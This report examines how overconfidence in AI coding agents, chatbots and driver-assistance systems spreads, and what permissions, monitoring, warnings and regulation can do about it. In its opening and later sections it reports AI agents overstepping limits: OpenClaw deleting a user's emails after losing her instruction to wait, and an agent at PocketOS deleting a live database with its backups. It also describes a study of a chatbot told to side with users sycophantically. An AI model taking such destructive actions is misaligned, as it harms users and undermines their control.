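OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, became popular in early 2026 as users posted about the jobs it had done for them. It can handle messages and run commands on a computer, and it is useful largely because people give it access to their accounts and files. Posts about such an agent show what it did with that access, but not what else it could have done. If Yue's agent had been able to suggest deletions but not carry them out, it could not have deleted her emails when it lost her instruction to wait.

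Her case is better evidence of the danger of broad permissions than of the influence of viral posts, because her overconfidence came from her own tests. Someone who copies a set-up from a video may copy the permissions without the precautions, such as a separate machine or a backup that the agent can't reach. At PocketOS, the agent could reach both the live database and its backups, and it deleted them.

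Users of coding agents need to know how much damage a mistake could do, as well as how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a user correctly believes that an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000. The mistake may take ten minutes to fix if the agent can only edit a copy of the code, but it may put a company out of business if the agent can delete the company's database.

Most developers seem more cautious about using AI on live systems than about using it to write code. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The survey did not cover hobbyists' home computers, where the files may matter just as much and nobody has set rules about access.

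### Trust fell as use rose

Developers' trust in AI coding tools fell for a time while their use of them grew, which would not be expected if communities were simply making developers more and more confident. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. Most respondents also said they were spending more time than they had expected fixing such code. This suggests that many had been overconfident about its correctness and became less so through their own use.

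Another possible explanation is that people who were skeptical from the start began using the tools as use spread, perhaps because an employer insisted. Their answers would lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 49 percent of daily users in the 2025 data trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust the tools may use them more often.

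Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) states that 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But the answer options changed between the two surveys, and the 87 percent includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
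| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The individual answers are more useful than the total. Only about one developer in 15 trusted AI with important decisions, and nearly half tied their trust to being able to check the result. Taken at face value, this is close to good calibration. But survey answers don't measure reliance, since people who sincerely believe in checking may lack the time for it. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied increasingly approved changes without comment.

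These respondents also chose to take part, and frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out. The figures probably leave out people who build apps by vibe coding and never visit a programming site, and people who have given up on programming forums because an agent answers their questions.

### When a slowdown goes viral

Developers can also learn from one another to expect too little of AI tools. METR's finding that AI made programmers slower spread widely and contradicted what enthusiasts were posting. It was a useful correction for people working on large projects they knew well. But the study tested tools from the first half of 2025, and the finding kept circulating after those tools were out of date. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalls that the original result was "all over the place"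 and says they had only just found the update METR had published in February.

People also exaggerated the update's findings. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that some posts claimed the update had found an 18 percent productivity boost, though METR had called the data unreliable. Depending on the forum, a reader could conclude that AI slows developers by a fifth or speeds them up by nearly as much. METR thought only that developers had probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and it could not determine how much more.

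Some skeptics kept up with the tools. In October 2025, Karpathy called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing a sudden leap in what they could do. A follower who remembered only his first opinion would by then have been badly out of date.

Knowing about past overconfidence may make people too cautious. In the May 2026 survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They were especially familiar with an earlier finding that developers felt faster while working more slowly. METR leans toward thinking this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but accepts that they may have given the earlier result too much weight, or that their work may suit AI less well.

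## How official guidance compares with what users tell each other

Most drivers learn what a driver-assistance system can do mainly by driving with it. This limits how much of their overconfidence can come from other people's videos and forum posts, and how much official manuals, warnings and training can correct it.

### Where drivers learn

McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018), in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 1,212 US owners of recent cars for the research foundation of AAA, a motoring association. Only about one in ten had looked online for information about their car's technology, and hardly any had tried a government website. To learn about adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, 48 percent had used the owner's manual and 34 percent trial and error. A quarter had not sought any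 information.

Many owners were overconfident anyway. When asked about adaptive cruise control, 24 percent chose the answer that it can brake successfully in any situation once it has detected a vehicle ahead. Even if everyone who searched online got this belief there, more than half of those who held it must have got it some other way.

Eight years later, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers for another AAA foundation study, *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Nearly three-quarters of those who had bought a car with adaptive cruise control had tried to learn about the system, most of them by driving with it. The table lists the other main sources they used.

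| Source | New-car buyers who tried to learn | Used-car buyers who tried to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 48% | 45% |
| Websites or online videos | 30% | 32% |
| Sales staff | 19% | 12% |
| Friends or family | 17% | 20% |

The survey had no separate category for forums, and "websites or online videos" includes the manufacturers' own, so at most 30 percent of the new-car buyers in the table learned from other users online. Including friends and family raises the maximum who learned from other users of any kind to 47 percent. The online share looks much higher than in 2018, but the 2026 respondents came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they probably spend more time online than most drivers.

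Interviews also point to trial and error. Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025) interviewed 23 experienced US drivers for *Exploring the Learning Strategies of Drivers Using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* and found that this was their main way of learning. Uhlving, Høye and Weyde (2024) interviewed eight drivers for *How do Car Owners Familiarize and Adapt to Unfamiliar Vehicle Technologies?* and found that they consulted neither manuals nor the internet. One knew the manual was online but asked, "who has time for that?"

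Even people who say they want official guidance often don't read it. In the 2026 survey, 88 percent said they would like to learn about a new car's systems when buying it, and 29 percent of those said they would spend more than half an hour on it. Near the end of the survey, the researchers showed 3,582 people a link to a site that explained the systems. Only 11 percent clicked on it, and 4 percent looked at any of the explanations. The survey's length may have put some people off.

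In the survey, no more than 15 percent of buyers recalled a seller explaining the conditions a system needs or when it might not work as expected. Forty percent of people who borrowed a car from friends or relatives said somebody had mentioned its adaptive cruise control, compared with 19 percent of people who rented one. The survey doesn't show whether what the borrowers heard was accurate.

These results make it unlikely that online communities are the main source of most drivers' beliefs. But the surveys asked how people had tried to learn. Someone who laughs at a clip of a driver asleep in a moving Tesla wouldn't report that as trying to learn, but may still conclude that the car can drive itself.

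### Enthusiasts may be different

Tesla owners seem to rely on other users more than most drivers do. More than half of Mukherjee and colleagues' interviewees named YouTube as a source of information, though that sample leaned toward social media users. Surveys of drivers in general can easily miss such a difference. Only 59 of the 1,380 respondents to the 2018 survey owned a Tesla, so even if all 59 had relied on forums, they would have added about 4 percentage points to the overall share of respondents who did.

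Enthusiasm can also lead to overconfidence by itself. Mason and colleagues describe a study in which Novakazi and colleagues interviewed Volvo Cars employees, who fell into three groups. Skeptics neither trusted nor used the driver-assistance systems. "Conscious users" adjusted their use to the situation. Enthusiasts used the systems as often as possible, sometimes in ways the makers did not intend, and trusted them too much. If enthusiasts also post the most, their overconfidence could reach more cautious drivers, though the interviews did not test this.

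### One car with two names

An experiment for AAA's foundation shows that official information can cause overconfidence even when it contains no false statements. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers who had never used a system that both steers and controls speed. All of them learned about the same car, a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system that works only on certain highways. The researchers covered the logos and told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive".

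The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive groups received the same safety information. The DriveAssist materials emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasized what the system could do and how much work it saved. A third of each group read a printed guide, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a freeway.

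Some of the differences in emphasis were subtle. The AutonoDrive guide had a photo of a smiling driver with hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist guide showed hands resting near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until the part about limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher threw his hands up off the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

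The participants answered questions about the system, drove it for about 31 miles on a Maryland highway with a researcher beside them, and then answered many of the same questions again. After the training, all but two of the 90 knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would prevent a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking toward the lane. The system probably would not have prevented most of these collisions. The group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using it.

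| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind it | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, whole drive | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, whole drive | 54% | 70% |
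| Took more than 5 seconds to retake control | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

The researchers sampled hand and foot positions from four two-minute stretches of video. These positions show greater confidence but not misuse, since Super Cruise allows hands-free driving. Slow reactions would be more worrying. Near the halfway point, the system reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without warning. The gap between 6 and 23 percent comes from only about half a dozen people. The researchers' main comparison used a 4-second limit, and by that measure the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22). The researchers also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, and others may have been waiting to be told.

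The foundation's own fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), is less careful. It states that people in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take more than 5 seconds, but doesn't mention that the main comparison showed no clear difference. Someone who read only the fact sheet would be too confident about the finding.

The evidence that the training format affected reactions is stronger. Drivers who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to retake control within 4 seconds (p = 0.043). They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who had read the guide and 49 percent for those who had watched the video. They rated their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group rated theirs. Watching an expert use a system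 safely may teach people to operate it while making them less ready to take over.

### How true information misleads

No guide can cover every situation a driver will meet, so drivers have to judge the rest from their general impression of the system. A guide that lists the limits once but repeats the strengths makes the limits seem minor. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group in seven of 18 everyday situations, and more confident, though not significantly, in the other 11. Its members had apparently formed a generally favorable view of the system and applied it to whatever the researchers asked about.

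Noticing the exaggeration may not be enough to correct for it. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent thought the name oversold the system, yet the group as a whole expected too much of it. But the people who noticed the exaggeration may not have been the ones who overestimated the system. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of the wording, pictures and tone of voice.

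Driving did not correct the false beliefs either. After the drive, the groups differed clearly on only three of the eight possible collisions, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident about five of the eight while the AutonoDrive group's confidence hadn't changed significantly. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27 to 62 percent. The drive had given them few chances to discover what the system couldn't do, and half an hour without trouble seems to have improved their opinion of the system as a whole.

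Drivers who do meet a system's limits may end up trusting it too little. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control. One group read a description that left out potential problems. These drivers trusted the system at first, but over three drives their trust fell below that of people who had read an accurate description or one with invented problems added. One-sided information may therefore make people overconfident while failures are rare, but lead them to distrust the system when failures are common.

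The AAA experiment tested training materials, so it is only indirect evidence about posts by users. Owners' videos often don't mention the system's limits at all, which could mislead viewers more than the AutonoDrive guide did. But people may be more skeptical of a stranger on YouTube than of an instructor who is about to let them drive the car.

### Faults the manual doesn't list

Drivers usually get official guidance before they have much experience, and then forget the parts they don't need. In another study that Singer and Jenness describe, 15 people learned about adaptive cruise control and drove with it ten times over two months. They tended to forget limits from the training that they never encountered on the road. One false belief AAA (2022) has warned about is that a driving-assistance system will react to stationary objects in its lane, such as construction cones. A driver could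 believe this for years before encountering such an object.

Drivers pay more attention to guidance they receive during the drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) summarizes a study in which drivers on a 107-mile route could play short, optional interactive lessons at set points. More than 80 percent of those who had access to them completed most or all of the lessons. The study measured only whether people used the training, not whether they understood the system better afterwards.

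Other users can supply details that official guidance lacks. A manual often describes every optional system for a model, marking each "if equipped", so owners may not be able to tell which ones their own car has. Someone with the same version can tell them. Users can also report a new fault the day an update comes out. For example, other owners could learn more about a faulty 2021 version of Tesla's software from Kim Paquette's video than from the company, which was not publishing performance data.

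But users also report faults that don't exist. A car-sharing company told Uhlving and colleagues that customers had complained about the front suspension when they felt a jolt in the steering wheel. Mechanics found nothing wrong, and the company suspected that the jolt came from the lane-keeping system working normally. An engineer or a good manual could have explained this, but if drivers like these post a warning instead, readers may switch off a system that has no fault.

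Official sources aren't consistent either. Tesla's manual and disclaimers require constant supervision, but in 2024 US regulators objected that the company's social media posts encouraged people to see the car as a chauffeur. McDonald and colleagues describe a study in which researchers posed as customers at 18 US dealerships. Six salespeople explained the safety technology thoroughly, and two gave incorrect information that could have endangered a driver.

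A manufacturer wants to sell cars and avoid lawsuits, so it has reason to write both exciting advertisements and long lists of warnings. Owners rarely have to worry about being sued over a post, but they may want attention, referral rewards, or reassurance that they bought the right car. These motives are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as a fault that the manufacturer admits or a fan complains about.

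### Do disclaimers on chatbots work?

Few people read a manual before they use a chatbot, so most of the official guidance they see is a short notice on the screen or a caution within an answer. These cautions have become rare in answers to medical questions. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025, and counted the answers that said the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. At the 2025 rate, someone who asked 20 questions would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no disclaimer.

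The fall in useful caution may be much smaller than Sharma and colleagues reported. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, which tells a patient what to do and is often more helpful than a statement about the AI's qualifications. Their 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested the models through the programming interface, so they would have missed any standing notice in the consumer apps. They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05 percent in 2025, but their results for the four models from that year average about 10 percent.

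More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers with their readings of medical images, which would be reasonable if inaccuracy were the only reason for the disclaimers. But the disclaimers did not match the danger very well. Across all years, they appeared in 12.6 percent of answers about mental health and only 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies.

It isn't clear that bringing disclaimers back would change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also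 warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot's competence, but only by about a ninth of a standard deviation. Neither made people reliably less sure they were right or more willing to apologize or make amends, though the results don't rule out a small effect on how sure they were. Most users apparently understood the warning about the chatbot but didn't apply it to the advice they had just received. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

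The experiment concerned flattery about personal conflicts, and a warning might work better for factual questions that people can check. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users may stop noticing a disclaimer they see all the time, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that warning labels have worked better against false news stories, where fact-checkers attach them to particular claims. Users' posts can be specific in the same way. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives a lawyer no reason to check one citation rather than another. A lawyer who has read about Steven Schwartz, whose chatbot invented court cases, knows to check that the cited cases exist. No published experiment seems to have compared a general disclaimer with another user's account of a specific failure. Such an experiment would help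 test whether communities can correct overconfidence better than companies do.

### Permissions for coding agents

Official guidance for coding agents includes precautions that users can easily leave out when they pass it on. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code in 2025, the agent normally asked for permission before it edited a file or ran a command that could change the system. Users could turn these checks off with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic advised using this option in a container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) without internet access, because the agent might otherwise destroy or leak data.

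Users who recommend the option to others have little reason to mention the container, because setting one up takes much longer than typing the command and the agent works without it. The shortened advice is accurate about the time saved, and most people who follow it will have no trouble, so many can honestly recommend it in turn. Nobody has counted how often such recommendations leave out the precaution.

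Anthropic also gave mixed guidance. It warned about the option but suggested it for routine jobs such as fixing minor errors in code style. The company had a reason to suggest it despite the warning, since constant permission requests make an agent slower and more annoying to use.

Users who turn the checks off aren't necessarily careless, because frequent requests are hard to take seriously. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once every ten days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and may well approve it unread. A developer who follows the official advice to review every request could then be at greater risk than one who turns the requests off but runs the agent in a container, where a mistake can do less damage.

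## What developers and regulators can do about it

General warnings have little effect on what people do with a chatbot's advice, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their banners. Developers and regulators can instead change which demonstrations people see, show other users' results inside the product, make careless use harder, or restrict what companies claim. Some of these measures correct a user's beliefs, while others, such as limiting what an agent can delete, prevent harm even if the user stays overconfident.

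### More honest demonstrations

The easiest measure is for companies to stop promoting misuse. Elon Musk, for example, could have chosen not to repost the clip of Larry, a 98-year-old who said he did not watch the road in his Tesla. A company that stops sharing such clips gives up only publicity, but the benefit is uncertain because nobody has measured how many drivers imitate them. The measure also has limited reach, since Larry's interview would still have been online without Musk's repost.

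Companies could also state how many attempts a demonstration took and show the ones that failed. Anthis and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would lower viewers' expectations, though not necessarily to the right level. A company that reported every attempt could still inflate its success rate by rehearsing beforehand or choosing easy tasks. It would be harder to cheat if outsiders chose the tasks and the company announced the test in advance.

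A published failure rate is more useful than any video if it comes with a definition of failure, the number of attempts or miles covered, and the version and conditions it applies to. A driver tempted to look away from the road needs to know how often drivers had to intervene. Tesla's figure for major collisions doesn't show this. Chatbot companies should publish a separate failure rate for each kind of task.

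### What a user-run tracker can measure

When companies don't publish such rates, users sometimes collect them. Volunteers report their drives to TeslaFSDtracker.com, including the distance and any interventions. These reports can be used to calculate how often drivers intervene per mile, which videos alone don't show.

The site can count only the drives that people report. Suppose volunteers make 1,000 drives of 10 miles each, and 250 of those drives include one critical intervention each. The true figure is 40 miles per intervention, but the site's figure could be higher or lower depending on which drives people report.

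| Drives that volunteers report | Miles reported | Interventions reported | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | 250 | 40 |
| All drives with an intervention, half of the others | 6,250 | 250 | 25 |
| Half of the drives with an intervention, all of the others | 8,750 | 125 | 70 |

Volunteers also differ in when they take over, and nobody knows what the car would have done if they had waited. A nervous driver may record a critical intervention in a situation where a relaxed driver would record nothing.

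Comparisons between versions are safer if the same people report in the same way, but they can still mislead if those people change which roads they drive on. Suppose a car needs an intervention every 100 miles on easy roads and every 10 miles on hard ones, and volunteers do 90 percent of their driving on easy roads. The tracker shows 53 miles per intervention. An update then doubles both distances, and the volunteers are pleased enough to start doing half of their driving on hard roads. The tracker now shows 36 miles, so the software looks worse even though it goes twice as far between interventions on both kinds of road.

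Trackers could reduce these biases by recording drives automatically, separating data by road type, and asking volunteers to commit in advance to reporting every trip for a month. Experts at a 2023 workshop suggested building near-miss reporting into cars' navigation and voice commands, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024). That would make reporting easier, but drivers could still choose not to report embarrassing mistakes.

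### Showing other users' results inside the tool

Developers who want to know how a coding assistant has worked for others usually have to stop and search a forum. In August 2022, Cheng and colleagues explored what would happen if the assistant showed them this information. They held video calls of about an hour with 11 developers who had used GitHub Copilot and had not taken part in the team's earlier interviews. They asked the developers to imagine working with features that existed only as pictures.

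One picture showed a window that a developer could open beside a suggestion from Copilot. The window displayed how many other users had received the suggestion, what percentage had accepted, edited or rejected it, and how often the code had passed later tests. It also showed likes and users' job titles. Other pictures showed a collection of short videos in which Copilot users could share what happened just before and after a suggestion. The tool would record the videos automatically to save users the effort.

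The developers generally found the statistics useful, especially for unfamiliar languages and tasks. One said they would "definitely have more trust" after seeing that 578 other people had received the same snippet. Another objected that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with their own code, where a bug would be a "100 percent fail for me". A third developer often rejected suggestions because they were only experimenting, so a high rejection rate might not mean the code was bad. Participants wanted to know why people had accepted or rejected a suggestion and how similar their tasks were.

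Showing users acceptance rates could also inflate those rates. If the first ten users accept a flawed code suggestion and the next thousand accept it because others did, the display will show more than a thousand acceptances based on ten people's judgment. The share of suggestions that passed later tests is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what users think of the code.

Automatic recording would make it easier to post ordinary work, but users would still decide which recordings to share. One participant thought that lots of videos of "amazing things" would raise newcomers' expectations. Others worried about interruptions, or about revealing passwords and their performance at work. Nobody used the features, so the sessions show what developers wanted but not whether the features would have made their trust more accurate.

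*Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (Wang, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested a working chatbot based on a similar idea. The chatbot found relevant posts on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, used them to write an answer, and displayed them beside it with their authors, votes and views. The 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, completed four tasks, each with a different kind of help.

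| Help | "The information is reliable" (1 to 7) | "I felt very confident using it" (1 to 7) | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that showed the posts | 6.50 | 6.43 | 9.5 minutes |
| Same chatbot without the posts | 5.21 | 5.36 | 8.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.64 | 4.57 | 10.0 minutes |
| Browsing Kaggle | 5.07 | 3.89 | 11.6 minutes |

The first two chatbots generated answers in the same way, so displaying the posts seems to have raised perceived reliability by 1.3 points. It did not significantly improve participants' grades (p = 0.08). Participants got better grades with either chatbot than with GPT-4o alone or browsing, but the comparison with GPT-4o also reflects the use of Kaggle's posts to write the answers.

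Higher trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the chatbot too little. That may have been true here, since participants who used it without seeing the posts scored an average of 5.21 out of 6. But the researchers did not assess the accuracy of individual answers, so they can't tell whether the posts increased trust in correct answers more than in wrong ones. Testing this would require a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers.

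Showing users the community posts behind a chatbot's answer could have both good and bad effects. In one study, 22 participants opened original posts, and ten said one reason was to check the chatbot's answer. However, 16 participants sorted the posts by votes instead of relevance. In a follow-up study with 12 of the participants, one said that likes and views made the chatbot seem more reliable because they showed that other people agreed. But the voters had approved a person's post and had never seen the answer the chatbot based on it.

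### Expressed uncertainty and pauses for thought

A system can signal doubt about a particular answer, which is more informative than a general disclaimer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI introduced its answers with first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

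Phrases that express uncertainty help only if they appear more often when the system is likely to be wrong. Otherwise users may ignore them or distrust good answers as much as bad ones. Numerical confidence scores can mislead too. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which such scores distorted people's view of the quality of a model's output.

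Developers can also make users think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of this with 199 participants who had to choose how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some made their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's recommendation, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

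Pausing before every AI answer can take more time than it saves. If a user receives 50 answers a day, a ten-second pause before each adds up to about 42 minutes in a five-day week. The pauses save time overall if they prevent one 50-minute repair a week, but not if they prevent only one a month. It makes more sense to pause only before actions such as sending money or deleting files. A company that slows everything down may also lose customers. One developer interviewed for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* would consider giving up Copilot if it ever slowed them down.

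### Limits on what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's permissions protect even users who trust it too much. Developers can make the safest settings the default, require separate approval for irreversible actions, and keep backups where the agent can't reach them, which was not the case at PocketOS.

Users who find an agent's limits annoying may remove them. Claude Code, for example, has an option to skip permission checks. A sandbox, which confines the agent to approved files and websites, makes this less tempting because the agent can work freely inside it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. With fewer requests, users are more likely to read each one. The sandbox still can't protect anything the user puts inside it, such as an email account the agent needs for sending emails.

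### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring also works regardless of what the driver has seen online. Some cars detect slight turns of the steering wheel, while others use a camera to check the driver's eyes and head. If the driver ignores warnings to pay attention, the car may slow down and lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system.

IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. A better system would detect both where drivers are looking and whether their hands are free to steer, warn them quickly in several ways, and stop the car safely if they don't respond.

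Drivers can learn to satisfy the monitor without paying more attention. In 2024 IIHS also reported on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. With practice they answered the warnings faster, so fewer escalated. But they also spent more of the time around the warnings doing something else, with their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which helps explain why some owners see them as a nuisance and look for ways to defeat them.

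Adding warnings may not be enough to make drivers pay more attention. Tesla's 2023 recall added them, and in April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Cameras are harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, but they can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. Some people will also object to cameras collecting images of them.

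### Names and advertisements

California has forced Tesla to change how it describes its driver-assistance systems. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The case concerned written marketing, mainly on Tesla's website, including the claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

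An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using the name in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

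Tesla sued the California DMV on February 13, 2026, to overturn the agency's false advertising ruling, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn “False Advertising” Ruling on Autopilot* (2026). Tesla argues that the agency unfairly and baselessly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. If Tesla wins, it could return to the old names.

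The ruling on misleading names may have had the unintended effect of helping Tesla sell more subscriptions to a product still called "Full Self-Driving". In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which Electrek (2026) pointed out directed owners toward the paid system.

Names seem to affect expectations. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 people, 48 percent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the names of four other systems. The survey didn't mention the brands, but many people had probably heard of Autopilot, so their answers may reflect years of news and owners' videos as well as the name itself. In the AAA foundation's 2020 experiment, a new name and more enthusiastic training together made drivers overconfident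 about an unchanged car. Neither study shows that renaming a famous product would correct the beliefs of people who already know it.

Other authorities have also restricted how carmakers describe driver assistance:

- In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". By May 2026 Tesla was calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" there, which Electrek (2026) considered a more truthful name.
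- UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in 2024 and applies in many countries outside the United States, requires manufacturers not to mislead customers about a driver-assistance system's capabilities. In October 2026 Tesla dropped its "Self-Driving" branding to appease European regulators, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).
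- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offense for businesses to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The act also lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorized as self-driving. The government has been introducing the act in stages and aimed to have all of it working in the second half of 2027.

These rules apply to companies, so an owner in any of these places can still call the car self-driving in an unpaid video, and viewers may believe the owner more than an advertisement. More accurate advertising might lead fewer owners to use such language, but nobody has tested this. The experts at the 2023 workshop said the effects of advertising and social norms still needed research.

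### Paid and unpaid endorsements

US rules on endorsements cover some posts by users. The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any connection to the seller that viewers would not expect and that could affect how much they believe the post. Along with payment, the 2023 version lists free products, early access and the chance to appear in a company's promotions as possible connections. A creator paid by Google or Microsoft should therefore disclose that connection. In many cases, so should a tester who got Tesla's software before other customers or who earns rewards through a referral link.

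The guides also cover advertisements that present a customer's experience when most customers can't expect the same. In these cases, the company should state what customers can generally expect. The guides don't cover an owner who bought the car and posts about it without any reward, but if the company uses that owner's clip to sell the product, the clip becomes part of its advertising. If the FTC strictly applied the guidance on unusual results to a reposted video of a perfect drive, Tesla would have to state how often other drivers need to intervene.

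The guides aren't binding regulations, so the FTC has to show in each case that a practice was deceptive. A separate rule that took effect in October 2024 allows fines for fake reviews and for paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. Sincere praise from a real customer violates neither the guides nor the rule, even if it leaves out nine failed attempts. Extending the law to such posts would mean regulating what ordinary people say about products they use, and could discourage honest reports of failures.

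### The $243 million verdict

Liability can make companies pay when overconfidence contributes to a death. In 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla on Autopilot and crashed, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

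The jury heard about Musk's public statements on Autopilot, which Tesla later argued had misled jurors (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). A company therefore can't count on a driver's obvious carelessness, or its own warnings, to protect it from liability.

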